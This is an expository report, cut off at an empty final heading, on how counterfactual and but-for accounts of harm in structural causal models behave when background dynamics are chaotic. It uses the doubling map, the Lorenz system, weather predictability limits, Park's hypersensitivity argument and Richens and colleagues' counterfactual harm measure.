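# Counterfactual harm in structural causal models when background dynamics are chaotic

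## Causal models, counterfactuals and chaos

Counterfactual theories of harm compare what happened to a person with what would have happened had somebody acted differently. Structural causal models make the comparison precise by using a set of equations to recompute the result after changing an action and leaving the background circumstances as they were. This method has problems in chaotic systems, such as the atmosphere, where a tiny change now alters nearly every detail of the distant future.

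Suppose a woman opens a window one morning. The puff of air disturbs the air in the street, the disturbance grows, and eight weeks later the weather across the North Atlantic differs in detail from what it would have been had she left the window shut. That week a storm brings a branch down on a man in Galway. Such accidents are rare, so he would almost certainly have walked home unhurt if she had left the window shut. Yet opening it did not make his injury more likely, since beforehand, leaving it shut was just as likely to lead to one. Her act was *probability-neutral*: it changed which outcomes occurred without changing the probability of any of them. On the most natural definition of harm, she nonetheless harmed him.

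### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) has one equation for each variable. In the standard form, which Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use, each observable variable is a deterministic function of its direct causes and a noise term:

xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of xᵢ, eᵢ)

The sign := marks an assignment, in which the right side determines the left but not the reverse. The arrows from cause to effect may not form a loop. The noise terms are *exogenous*, meaning that the model has no equations for them. They represent whatever the model leaves unexplained, and a probability distribution over them completes the model. This distribution is the only source of randomness in an SCM, so the values of the noise terms together determine the values of all the other variables.

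An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Running the altered model over the whole noise distribution gives the *interventional distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes if somebody sets X to x. A well-run randomised trial estimates this distribution.

### Computing a counterfactual

Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, has an example small enough to work by hand. Let T be 1 if a patient takes a drug and 0 if not, and let S be 1 if the patient ends up in good health. A noise term E equals 1 for nine patients in ten, and

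S := E·T + (1 − E)·(1 − T).

The drug works for patients with E = 1, so S equals T. For the remaining tenth, who may have some hidden frailty, S is the opposite of T, so they do well only without the drug. Treating a patient leads to good health with probability 0.9, and not treating leads to good health with probability 0.1. A doctor who knows nothing about E should therefore treat.

Now a particular patient takes the drug and ends up ill. To find out what would have happened otherwise, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's recipe of abduction, action and prediction:

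1. Infer the noise. With T = 1 the equation reduces to S = E, and S is 0, so E = 0. The probability of that value was 10% before anyone saw the outcome; now it is 100%.
2. Change the action. Replace the equation for T with T := 0.
3. Recompute, keeping E at the inferred value. S := 0·0 + 1·1 = 1.

Without the drug, this patient would have been well. The drug made her ill even though it raises the chance of good health by 80 percentage points. Both claims can be true because the interventional distribution averages over everybody's noise, while the counterfactual uses what can be inferred about hers from her outcome. Usually the evidence doesn't fully determine the noise, so step one gives an updated distribution over noise values and step three gives a probability instead of a definite answer.

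### From counterfactuals to causes and harms

Under the *but-for test*, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The drug passes this test for this patient. When the counterfactual is uncertain, the statistical counterpart is the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the act, given that both occurred. In the drug example, this probability is 1.

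The *counterfactual comparative account* of harm adds a judgement about welfare. An act harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Richens and colleagues call this the most widely accepted definition of harm and build a numerical measure on it. They also point out that the definition requires specifying what would have been done instead. The natural comparison is a placebo for a new medicine and standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision. The chosen alternative is called the *default action*. In the window example, the default action is leaving the window shut.

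### Adding time

The drug example has a single step between action and outcome, whereas the weather has a great many. Aalaila and colleagues handle this by unrolling the system, making a fresh copy of its variables for each moment:

X_t := F(X_{t−1}) + U_t

Here X_t is the state at step t, F is the law of motion, and U_t is the noise at that step. Causes always lie in the present or the past, so the graph has no loops even if the physical system has feedback. For example, rain cools the ground, and cooler ground alters the next rain, but the unrolled model represents these as variables at different times. A second equation, with its own noise, links each hidden state to imperfect measurements of it.

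To find out what would have happened with the window shut, one would recover the state of the atmosphere that morning and every later outside disturbance U_t, shut the window in the model, and run F forward for eight weeks. In a stable system, this would produce roughly the same weather, because the effect of the window would die away and the shared disturbances would determine the later weather. In a chaotic system, F widens the gap between the two outcomes even though they share every later disturbance.

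### What makes a system chaotic

Chaotic systems show *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*: nearby starting states separate exponentially. If two states differ at first by a small amount δ₀, the difference after time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · exp(λt).

The rate λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) strictly define it as the average growth rate, (1/t)·ln(δ(t)/δ₀), in the limit where first the initial difference δ₀ shrinks to zero and then the time t goes to infinity. Neighbouring trajectories separate if the exponent is positive and converge if it is negative.

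Solving for the time at which the error reaches the largest tolerable size Δ gives the *predictability horizon*, T ≈ (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ₀). *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) traces the notion to a 1986 paper by Lighthill. Because the horizon grows only logarithmically as the initial error δ₀ shrinks, large gains in precision extend it only a little. One of the paper's examples is the logistic map, which sends a number x between 0 and 1 to 4x(1 − x). Its exponent λ is ln 2, so small errors double at each step on average. With an initial error of one part in a billion and a tolerance of a tenth, the formula allows about 27 steps. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds about ten more.

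Prediction may be even harder in turbulent fluids. The formula assumes that errors stay very small, but Valadão and colleagues stress that this assumption soon fails in a flow with eddies of many sizes. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that in some such fluids, two almost identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time that reducing the initial error cannot lengthen. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) divides error growth into an exponential stage and a later stage in which errors grow as a power of time. *When tiny convective spread affects a midlatitude jet* (2025) cites evidence that differences spread to successively larger scales of weather in three stages.

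Valadão and colleagues also simulate a disturbance as small as a butterfly's, at the scale where friction smooths out motion, in a simplified model of turbulence. The disturbance shrinks at first, then grows exponentially, and thermal noise limits how far it can shrink. The model has no spatial layout, so it is quite unlike a real street, but the result suggests that friction delays the effect of a puff from a window without preventing it.

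Making an act probability-neutral requires *mixing*, in which any initial region of states spreads out until its location no longer affects the probabilities of later events. In symbols, for regions A and B of the space of states, the probability of starting in A and being in B at time t tends to P(A)·P(B) as t grows. Separation of trajectories is not enough, because some chaotic systems do not mix. For example, a system might jump between two halves of its space at every step and behave chaotically within each half. Neighbouring trajectories separate quickly, but the half the system started in still determines which half it is in a thousand steps later. In the window case, mixing lets the probability of a storm on a given day return to its ordinary value for the season, whether or not she opened the window. That the real atmosphere mixes is a working assumption that has not been proved.

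### How far ahead the weather is predictable

The conventional limit for predicting day-to-day weather is about two weeks. According to Penn State's report on a 2019 study led by its meteorologist Fuqing Zhang, mid-latitude forecasts are reliable for nine to ten days and could gain another four or five over the coming decades. Žagar and Szunyogh disputed the study's methods. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) restates the result as at most five extra days, assuming a nearly perfect model and a reduction in initial-state error, for example to a tenth of its present size.

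*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reports a much longer figure. Vonich and Hakim searched for the starting states from which GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, best reproduced the weather that actually followed. Forecasts from those states kept useful skill for 27.5 days and statistically detectable skill for 33. But the search relied on data about the later weather, and nobody yet knows how to find such states in advance. The states also improved forecasts from a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less, with the reduction in error peaking at 21% on day four. A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting state and got similar improvements. So some of the extra range probably comes from starting states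 that compensate for GraphCast's faults.

Two weeks remains the sensible forecast horizon for working forecasters, with perhaps a month as an optimistic bound for large-scale patterns. Eight weeks is beyond both. A longer horizon would only postpone the puzzle, because in Vonich and Hakim's own test, nearly identical starting states still separated inside GraphCast, with the difference doubling about once a day.

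### Chaos is not the same as chance

A chaotic system without noise is deterministic, so it always evolves the same way from exactly the same state, whereas a truly random process can evolve differently from the same state. We use probability to describe the chaotic system because we don't know its state exactly, and Angelidis and colleagues note that past the prediction horizon, the effective description is in terms of random processes. An observer may be unable to tell the two kinds of system apart, and Lorenz called certain fluids "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

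Counterfactuals do distinguish them. To simplify the arithmetic, we can raise the man's risk to 1% and compare two models of his day. In the first, a noise term independent of the window equals 1 with probability 1%, and the branch hits him whenever it does. In the second, the window perturbs a chaotic state, and the branch hits him whenever that state lands in a region that contains it 1% of the time. Under either model, any experiment comparing open and shut windows would show a 1% risk in both arms. But if the window was open and the branch hit him, the models differ on what would have happened with the same noise and the window shut. Under the first, the branch would certainly still have hit him, while under the second he would have escaped with a probability of about 99%.

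### One outcome, many couplings

What differs between the two models is the *coupling* of his two potential outcomes, the one with the window open and the one with it shut. A coupling is a joint distribution for both that agrees with the separate distribution of each. An SCM supplies one automatically, because its alternative futures share the same noise; *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) defines counterfactual distributions in just this way. Given a 1% risk under each action, here are three of the possibilities:

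| Coupling | Hurt either way | Hurt only if open | Hurt only if shut | Unhurt either way | If open and hurt, chance he would have escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | 1% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Independent | 0.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 98.01% | 99% |
| Never hurt in both | 0% | 1% | 1% | 98% | 100% |

For yes-or-no outcomes, *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) gives a formula for the probability that changing the action would flip the result. With these numbers it is 0.99 + 0.99 − 2q, where q is the probability of being unhurt either way. The two separate risks only narrow q to between 0.98 and 0.99, so the probability of a flip can be anywhere from 0 to 2%. The man has been hurt, so the relevant figure is the share of people hurt with the window open who would otherwise have escaped injury, and that can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

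More data of the same kind cannot narrow it. Each person receives one action and has one outcome, so a trial reveals the totals but not the individual cells. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) explains that even when every common cause is recorded, the data identify the distribution of each potential outcome but only bound the joint distribution. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), citing the statistician Philip Dawid, calls claims about the joint behaviour of noise under different interventions untestable in principle. The reason for picking the middle row for the window must therefore come from the physics. If two trajectories are as different after eight weeks as two drawn at random, a storm in one is hardly any evidence of a storm in the other.

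## How chaos makes a trivial act a but-for cause

The window story assumes that eight weeks is long enough for a puff of air to change the weather as much as a new random draw would. The atmosphere is too complicated to check this by hand, but a one-line chaotic model can be solved exactly. In that model, a push of less than a millionth goes from almost never mattering to being a but-for cause of nearly every misfortune in only twenty steps.

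### The doubling example

Let a number X between 0 and 1 represent the state of the weather. At each step X doubles and loses any whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In symbols, X(t+1) = 2X(t) mod 1. The starting value X(0) is equally likely to lie anywhere in [0, 1). A person suffers a misfortune if X(T), the state after T steps, falls in the danger zone [0, 0.01).

The action adds a push E to the starting value, drawn uniformly from [0, 2⁻²⁰] and independent of X(0). The largest possible push is just under one millionth. The default action is to add nothing. With A = 1 for the action and A = 0 for the default, the structural causal model is

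X(T) := 2ᵀ · (X(0) + A·E) mod 1, with a misfortune if X(T) < 0.01.

X(0) and E are the exogenous noise, and everything after the start is deterministic. The example and calculation are original to this report.

If the interval is bent into a circle so that 1 meets 0, the push rotates the starting point slightly. The starting point is uniformly distributed on the circle, and it remains so after the rotation. Doubling also preserves uniformity, because it stretches each half of the circle over the whole. X(T) is therefore uniform with or without the push, so the push is probability-neutral and the risk is 1% at every T under both actions.

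The counterfactual behaves quite differently, because doubling also doubles the gap between the pushed and unpushed states. After T steps the gap is 2ᵀ·E, which is uniform between 0 and 2ᵀ⁻²⁰. Call it g. While g is below 0.01, the push creates a misfortune that the default would have avoided only if the pushed state has just entered the danger zone and the unpushed state is still just short of it. That has probability g. Once g lies between 0.01 and 0.99, the two states can't both be in the zone, so the probability is the full 0.01. Averaging over the possible pushes gives these figures:

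| Steps T | Largest possible gap | Risk, with or without the push | Chance of a misfortune that the default would have avoided | Share of misfortunes after a push that the default would have avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000095 | 1% | 0.0000005 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 1% | 0.0005 | 5% |
| 13 | 0.0078 | 1% | 0.0039 | 39% |
| 15 | 0.031 | 1% | 0.0084 | 84% |
| 20 | 1 | 1% | 0.0099 | 99% |

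At T = 20 the gap is equally likely to be any distance around the circle, so the pushed state carries no information about the unpushed one. The two outcomes are exactly independent at this and every later step, and the chance of a misfortune with the push but not without it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. This is the "independent" coupling from the table of possible couplings, and here it follows from the dynamics, so it need not be assumed.

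Binary notation shows why it takes twenty steps. Doubling a binary fraction deletes its leading digit and shifts the rest one place left, so X(20) consists of the digits that began in the 21st place and beyond. A random push smaller than 2⁻²⁰ scrambles those digits. It may also carry into earlier digits, but the doubling has deleted those by step 20.

Suppose X(0) is 0.3 and the push is 0.205 × 2⁻²⁰, about two ten-millionths. Without the push, X(20) is 0.8 and nothing happens. With it, X(20) is 0.8 + 0.205 = 1.005, which wraps round to 0.005, and the misfortune occurs, so the push passes the but-for test. A push about 5% stronger would have carried the state to 0.015, just beyond the danger zone.

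The push also prevents misfortunes exactly as often as it creates them, since otherwise the two risks would differ. In *Predictability*, his talk on the butterfly effect, Lorenz (1972) made the same point about the weather. If a flap of a wing can help to generate a tornado, he said, "it can equally well be instrumental in preventing a tornado". He proposed that over the years tiny disturbances leave the frequency of tornadoes unchanged and at most alter their order.

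Other random disturbances do not drown out a small act in Pearl's counterfactual, because it removes only that act and keeps every other random input as it was. A commenter makes this point in *Does butterfly affect?*, a LessWrong forum discussion whose opening post argues that one butterfly's effect will not rise above random noise added to a chaotic system at all times. The post is right about the probabilities, but the doubling example supports the commenter on the counterfactual. If we add the same random disturbance N(t), however large, to both versions at every step, it cancels when we subtract one version from the other, and the gap is still 2ᵀ·E.

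The commenter also compares chaos to checking whether the sum of a long list of numbers is odd or even. Changing any single entry from odd to even flips the answer, so no entry is *the* cause any more than the others are. Similarly, if the woman who opened the window is a but-for cause of the man's injury, then her neighbour who slammed a car door that morning very probably is too.

### How long separation takes

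For other chaotic systems, the formula for the predictability horizon gives an estimate, with the size D of the region in which the system moves in place of the largest tolerable error:

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(D/δ₀)

In the doubling example, λ is ln 2, D is 1, and the act initially makes a difference δ₀ of at most 2⁻²⁰, so T = 20.

A more realistic test is the Lorenz system, a drastically simplified model of convection in a fluid, with three variables:

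dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

*Analytical and Numerical Studies of Noise-induced Synchronization of Chaotic Systems* (Toral, Mirasso and colleagues, 2001) gives its largest Lyapunov exponent as about 0.9 with these parameters. If an act shifts the state by a millionth of the system's width, then T ≈ 13.8/0.9, or about 15 units of the model's time. For an act a thousand times weaker, T is about 23 units. Making an act more trivial therefore only slightly delays when it becomes a but-for cause.

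A particular misfortune can start to depend on the act sooner than this, because the gap only has to exceed the width of the danger zone, not fill the whole system. Replacing D with 0.01 in the doubling example gives about 13 steps, and by then 39% of the misfortunes that follow a push would already not have happened under the default. A narrower zone would shorten the time further, so in this model rarer misfortunes become sensitive to the push earlier.

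The formula can also give too short a time, because it assumes that differences stay very small. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces the constant λ with a rate λ(δ) that depends on the current size δ of the difference. The time to separation is then the integral of d(ln δ)/λ(δ) from δ₀ to D. Larger differences generally grow more slowly, so the corrected time is longer. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues add in *Predictability*, a review of the field, that growth rates also fluctuate over finite times.

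For weather the correction is large. Lorenz reported that errors in fine detail, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less, while small errors in the broad weather pattern take about three days to double. As a rough illustration, if a disturbance needs twenty doublings, ten at one hour each and ten at three days each, it takes about a month to grow, compared with twenty hours if every doubling happened at the initial rate.

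### Dependence without a change in probability

In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, Brett Park argues that a tornado can depend counterfactually on a butterfly's flap and yet be probabilistically independent of it. Philosophers have long studied the opposite combination, correlation without counterfactual dependence. For example, a cock's crow regularly precedes the sunrise, but the sun would rise without it. Park thinks the combination in the butterfly case has had almost no attention, although it should be common in chaotic systems over long periods.

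His argument distinguishes an event under a rough description, such as "the butterfly flaps", from the exact way in which it happens. A butterfly can flap in countless slightly different ways, and it can also fail to flap in countless ways. Freeze the rest of the atmosphere in its exact actual state, k, and run all these versions forward for a long time. If the system mixes, the versions that lead to a tornado lie scattered finely among the flaps and among the non-flaps, like sprinkles in two cookies (the comparison is Park's). They make up the same small proportion of each:

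P(tornado | flap, k) ≈ P(tornado | no flap, k) ≈ P(tornado).

The probabilities we assign to each exact flap hardly matter, unless they vary as finely as the sprinkles do. Park uses this result to correct the philosopher Barry Loewer, who took the butterfly effect to mean that a flap can change the *probability* of a storm.

This independence is stronger than the one in the doubling example. There the default is a push of exactly zero, so somebody who knew X(0) perfectly would know whether the default leads to a misfortune. The risk under the default is 1% only for people who don't know X(0), which in practice means everyone. In Park's example, the butterfly can sit still in many ways, so the probabilities agree even when we know everything about the atmosphere except the butterfly.

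Park holds the rest of the atmosphere at its exact state instead of just keeping roughly the same weather, because the looser approach would make events depend on the flap even when it couldn't have affected them. Suppose there is a tornado on a distant planet that no signal from the butterfly could have reached. If we keep only that planet's rough conditions and run them forward, a tornado at that time and place is very improbable. We would have to say that it probably wouldn't have happened without the flap, which is absurd. Holding the exact state fixed removes this spurious dependence, while the Texas tornado still depends on the flap.

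#### What "would not have occurred" requires

Suppose the butterfly flapped and a tornado struck. On the philosopher David Lewis's analysis, a counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds in *all* the closest possible worlds where its antecedent holds. The claim "If the butterfly hadn't flapped, there would have been no tornado" is false on this analysis, because some ways of not flapping still lead to a tornado.

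Park replies that this standard would make almost every ordinary counterfactual false. We say that an ice cube left on the counter would have melted, even though a tiny fraction of its possible microscopic states would lead to a colder ice cube. We can say this because melting is overwhelmingly probable. A tornado in one small area at one particular time is very improbable, and after a long enough delay, its probability without the flap is just this ordinary low probability. So we may say, on the same grounds, that the tornado would not have occurred without the flap.

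Philosophers disagree about the status of counterfactuals whose consequents are only highly probable. Alan Hájek thinks that most of them are strictly false but still legitimate to assert. Dorothy Edgington thinks that a counterfactual with a false antecedent has no truth value and is acceptable to the degree that its consequent is probable given its antecedent. Park's argument requires only that its counterfactual have the same status as the one about the ice cube, which it does on either view.

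Awkwardly, the same probabilistic standard makes "if the butterfly flapped, there would be a tornado" false, because a tornado is just as improbable after a flap. Park accepts the widely held (though disputed) principle that such a conditional is automatically true when both events actually happened, and says that we need probabilities only when we leave the actual world. Even if we grant him this, much of the conclusion depends on tornadoes being rare. If we widen the danger zone in the doubling example to [0, 0.6), the push still scrambles the outcome as thoroughly after twenty steps, but a person who suffers the misfortune would have had only a 40% probability of escaping it, so we could not say that he would have escaped. In a fully mixed system, then, we can be most confident in the but-for verdict when the misfortune is rare, as are many of the accidents that people most want to explain.

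#### Insensitivity and hypersensitivity

Most people would assume that if two events are probabilistically independent, changing one makes no difference to the other, and often they are right. In Park's example, John sneezes in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. The tornado occurs in every scenario where he sneezes and every scenario where he doesn't. Its probability is the same either way because it is *insensitive* to the sneeze.

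In the butterfly example the probabilities also match, but many small changes to the flap would prevent the tornado. These changes are so finely interspersed with those that wouldn't prevent it that flapping and tornadoes are uncorrelated. Park calls this *hypersensitivity*. The doubling example moves from insensitivity to hypersensitivity as T grows, while the risk stays at 1%. At T = 0 the push almost never changes the outcome, but at T = 20 nearly every misfortune that follows the push would not have happened without it.

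Park argues that, because of hypersensitivity, nearly every event in a chaotic system also depends in this way on nearly every event in the distant past. He cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry for two oxygen atoms colliding in a closed container. By their 56th collision, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe noticeably changes where they collide.

Park thinks the ordinary concept of a cause does not determine whether the flap causes the tornado, partly because the flap is not a cause according to theories that require causes to raise the probability of their effects. The but-for test does give an answer, because after enough time in a mixing system, a rare outcome would almost certainly not have happened without the act.

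### When the effect is absent

Many systems never turn a trivial act into a but-for cause, and even a chaotic one takes time to do so. Until the separation time, a small act has only small effects. A nurse who closes a window a minute before a patient's heart stops hasn't changed the weather enough by then to affect anyone. The separation time varies between systems, and it can be short. Park puts the characteristic time 1/λ of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, at about five seconds. By the separation formula, a disturbance of one part in a million would then grow as large as the motion itself in little more than a minute.

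In a damped system, a small difference shrinks instead of growing. *Synchronization by noise* (Flandoli, Gess and Scheutzow, 2014) includes the example dX = −X dt + dW, in which a restoring force pulls X towards zero while random noise W jostles it. If two copies start from different points and receive the same noise, the noise cancels and the gap between them shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. After ten units of time, less than a twenty-thousandth of the original difference remains. An act can then change a later outcome only if the state lies almost exactly on the boundary between safety and harm.

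Chaotic systems also have damped directions, in which differences shrink. Park describes the baker's map, which stretches a square to twice its width, squashes it to half its height, then cuts it and stacks the halves. The map mixes, but two points that differ only in height get closer at every step, so an act that changed only the height would never matter. He doubts that this exception covers much in practice. In his simulation of the Lorenz system, a line of starting states spread over the whole region in which the system moves. He says this would happen even if the states differed in only one of the three variables, because the equations pass a difference in any one variable on to the others.

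#### Conserved and averaged quantities

Some outcomes depend only on quantities that chaos does not change. In a sealed, insulated box of gas, a nudge soon changes every molecule's path, but collisions cannot change the total energy. If the box bursts when its energy exceeds some limit, a nudge too weak to add appreciable energy will almost never decide whether it bursts. Park makes a related point about thermodynamic equilibrium. Nearly all the microscopic states available to the gas have the same temperature and pressure, so scrambling the microscopic state almost never changes either.

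Averaging can also keep a small push from changing the outcome, but only when the threshold for suffering lies well outside the average's spread. Lorenz noted that weekly average temperatures and weekly total rainfall may be predictable further ahead than individual weather patterns. In the doubling example, the average of X over 10,000 steps has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Suppose a person suffers whenever that average exceeds 0.45. This threshold is ten standard deviations below the expected value, so he suffers with or without the push. If the threshold were 0.5 instead, his probability of suffering would be about one half, and the push could easily change whether he suffers.

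#### Shared noise that pulls trajectories together

A counterfactual uses the same noise in both versions of the world, and sometimes that noise makes them converge. Mathematicians call this *synchronization by noise*. Flandoli and colleagues essentially define it to mean that trajectories from any two starting points approach each other when driven by the same noise.

Flandoli and colleagues' main example is a ball in a one-dimensional landscape with two valleys, dX = (X − X³) dt + σ dW. Without noise, a ball that starts just left of the central ridge settles in the left valley, and one that starts just right of it settles in the right valley. A tiny push across the ridge therefore has a permanent effect. The researchers prove that adding noise of any strength σ > 0 removes this effect in the long run, and that the same is true in higher dimensions.

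In one dimension, two balls driven by the same noise cannot pass each other, so the one on the left stays on the left. The noise also gives both balls the same probability distribution eventually, wherever they began. If one quantity is never larger than another and the two have the same distribution, they must be equal. Liu and Sun (2025), in *Synchronization by degenerate noise*, state the general version, which is that in systems that preserve order, losing this dependence on the starting point is equivalent to a form of synchronization. So an act can lose all influence over both the probabilities and what actually happens. Under the doubling map, the distribution also stops depending on the starting point, but the map wraps round instead of preserving order, and the two versions end up independent.

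Noise can synchronize systems that would be chaotic without it. Toral and colleagues added the same random noise to the equation for y in copies of the Lorenz system that started far apart. Weak noise left the copies uncorrelated. At a noise intensity of 40, the largest Lyapunov exponent fell from about 0.9 to about −0.2, and the copies merged. They explain that in one-dimensional maps, the exponent is the average of ln|slope| along the trajectory, and noise drives the system into flatter regions where nearby trajectories converge. The doubling map has a slope of 2 everywhere, so added noise can never synchronize it.

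Such simulations can mislead because computers round numbers. Toral and colleagues recount an earlier claim that noise synchronizes the logistic map, which later work traced to rounding. Once two simulated trajectories agree to the last digit the computer stores, they can never separate. Their own result for the chaotic Lorenz system also rests on simulation. Liu and Sun prove synchronization only for weak noise acting on z, with parameters at which the noiseless system settles to rest rather than behaving chaotically. They also prove that synchronization fails under strong noise, but their proof relies on special trajectories that start with x = y = 0 and keep those values forever, so typical trajectories might still merge.

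An intensity of 40 is very large for the Lorenz system, because over one unit of time the noise alone would typically move y by an amount comparable to its whole normal range. Both versions of the future would also share influences on the atmosphere, such as sunlight and the seasons, but nearly identical GraphCast forecasts still separate, which suggests that these influences are too weak to merge two versions of the weather.

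## Harm as a comparison with the noise held fixed

Richens and colleagues base one measure of harm on the but-for test, by asking how much better off a person would have been under the default action, given the same noise. The best argument for their measure is that it distinguishes between two medical treatments with identical survival rates. In a chaotic system, however, nearly every misfortune that follows a puff of air also counts as harm done by that puff.

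### The formula

Suppose an agent takes action a in context x, such as a patient's medical history, and the outcome is y. Let ā be the default action and U the utility of the person affected. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here Y_ā is the outcome the default would have produced, and the sum runs over every value y* it could have taken. The first factor, which comes from Pearl's recipe, is the probability of that alternative outcome given what actually happened. The second factor is the utility the person lost compared with that alternative. If the default would have left her no better off, the max sets her loss to zero, so possible gains never offset possible losses. The *benefit* b(a, x, y) has the same form with the two utilities swapped.

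The formula becomes simple when the outcome is either good (utility 1) or bad (utility 0). Somebody who does well has suffered no harm. For somebody who does badly, the harm is the probability that she would have done well under the default, which is the probability of necessity. Averaging over outcomes gives the *expected harm* of an action, which an agent who knew the model could work out before acting:

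E[h | a] = P(Y_ā = 1 and Y_a = 0)

Richens and colleagues prove that harm and benefit together account for the whole change in expected utility:

E[b | a] − E[h | a] = E[U | a] − E[U | ā]

The proof uses the identity max{0, u} − max{0, −u} = u, which holds for any number u. In each possible case, benefit minus harm therefore equals the difference between the two utilities. The difference in expected utility depends only on the two interventional distributions, so changing the coupling of the potential outcomes changes expected harm and expected benefit by the same amount. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged might involve no harm and no benefit, or large and equal amounts of both.

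Richens and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default action, which they treat as part of the question someone is asking. If a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a dying patient untreated, the natural default is no treatment, so the passer-by does no harm. If a doctor does the same when clinical guidelines require a treatment, the default is that treatment, and the doctor's inaction can be harmful. The default always has a harm of zero because the formula compares it with itself. Richens and colleagues stress that this makes it a baseline, not a morally preferable action.

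### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment, since treatment 1 cures 60% and half of the other 40% recover anyway.

Richens and colleagues model this with three independent hidden traits. Half of patients are robust and will recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient who takes treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, in which case she would also have died untreated. A patient who takes treatment 2 dies if she is allergic, even if she is robust. Patients who are both robust and allergic make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the total, and treatment 2 kills them when they would have lived untreated.

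| | Survival | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Harm to a patient who dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which is the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because the disease causes the deaths under that treatment, while the doctor causes those under treatment 2. No definition based only on survival rates can reflect this preference.

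Using the measure also doesn't require deciding which states are bad in themselves. Some philosophers define harming as causing a bad state, such as pain, disability or death. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of somebody's lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though having half a jackpot isn't a bad state. Comparing what the winner has with what they would have had correctly counts the theft as harm.

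### Why rewarding good outcomes is not enough

Designers can give a lower score to deaths under treatment 2 without using counterfactuals, but this does not guarantee that an agent will avoid harm. Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it averages a score J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome that occurred. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise would make the objective lead to a strictly harmful choice, even if the agent retrains on data from the changed environment.

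The two treatments show why a score that depends only on trial results can't rule out harmful choices in every population. In a second population, the drugs could exchange roles, so that treatment 1 kills allergic patients and treatment 2 never kills anybody who would have lived. Both treatments would still save 80%, so trials in the two populations would give the same results and the score would rank the treatments the same way in both. Ranking treatment 1 higher would lead the agent to a strictly harmful choice in the second population, ranking treatment 2 higher would do so in the first, and ranking them equally would permit a harmful choice in both. An objective that subtracts a penalty for expected harm avoids the problem, but computing the penalty requires a causal model.

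The theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. It also requires a default and two other actions whose utilities overlap, meaning that the best outcome under any one of them is better than the worst outcome under any other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would violate this assumption. The theorem establishes only that a damaging change exists, not how likely one is. Its proof also restricts which actions are available. Without such a restriction, an objective that always rewarded the default would be a counterexample, because the default causes zero harm and no alternative can cause less.

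A companion theorem applies to agents that maximize only the person's expected utility, and its proof is directly relevant to chaos. Richens and colleagues construct a case in which the default and another action have equal expected utility, and their potential outcomes are uncertain and independent of each other. The other action is strictly harmful because it has positive expected harm while the default has none.

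The doubling example satisfies these conditions from step 20 onwards, so by this standard the push is strictly harmful, and an agent indifferent between pushing and not pushing has a harmful objective. Anyone who thinks that a push harms nobody if it leaves the probabilities unchanged can reject this proof's example. The exchanged treatments are a better example, because a death from a drug allergy can be traced to the drug.

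### The same formula under chaos

Let the misfortune in the doubling example have utility 0 and its absence utility 1. The expected harm of the push is then the chance of a misfortune that the default would have avoided. After twenty steps, this chance is 0.0099. The expected benefit is also 0.0099, because the push doesn't change expected utility.

A person who suffers the misfortune counts as harmed to degree 0.99, because he would have escaped it with that probability under the default. Each person who doesn't suffer it counts as having benefited to degree 0.01. If somebody pushes a hundred people, on average one counts as greatly harmed and ninety-nine as very slightly benefited. About one of the hundred would have suffered without the push and escaped only because of it, but nobody can tell who he is.

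The totals can be very large, because one disturbance to the weather eventually affects everyone exposed to it. If a million people each face a 1% risk from a storm, and opening a window scrambles all their outcomes in this way, then the expected harm is 9,900 misfortunes caused and the expected benefit is 9,900 prevented.

#### What happens to the two treatments

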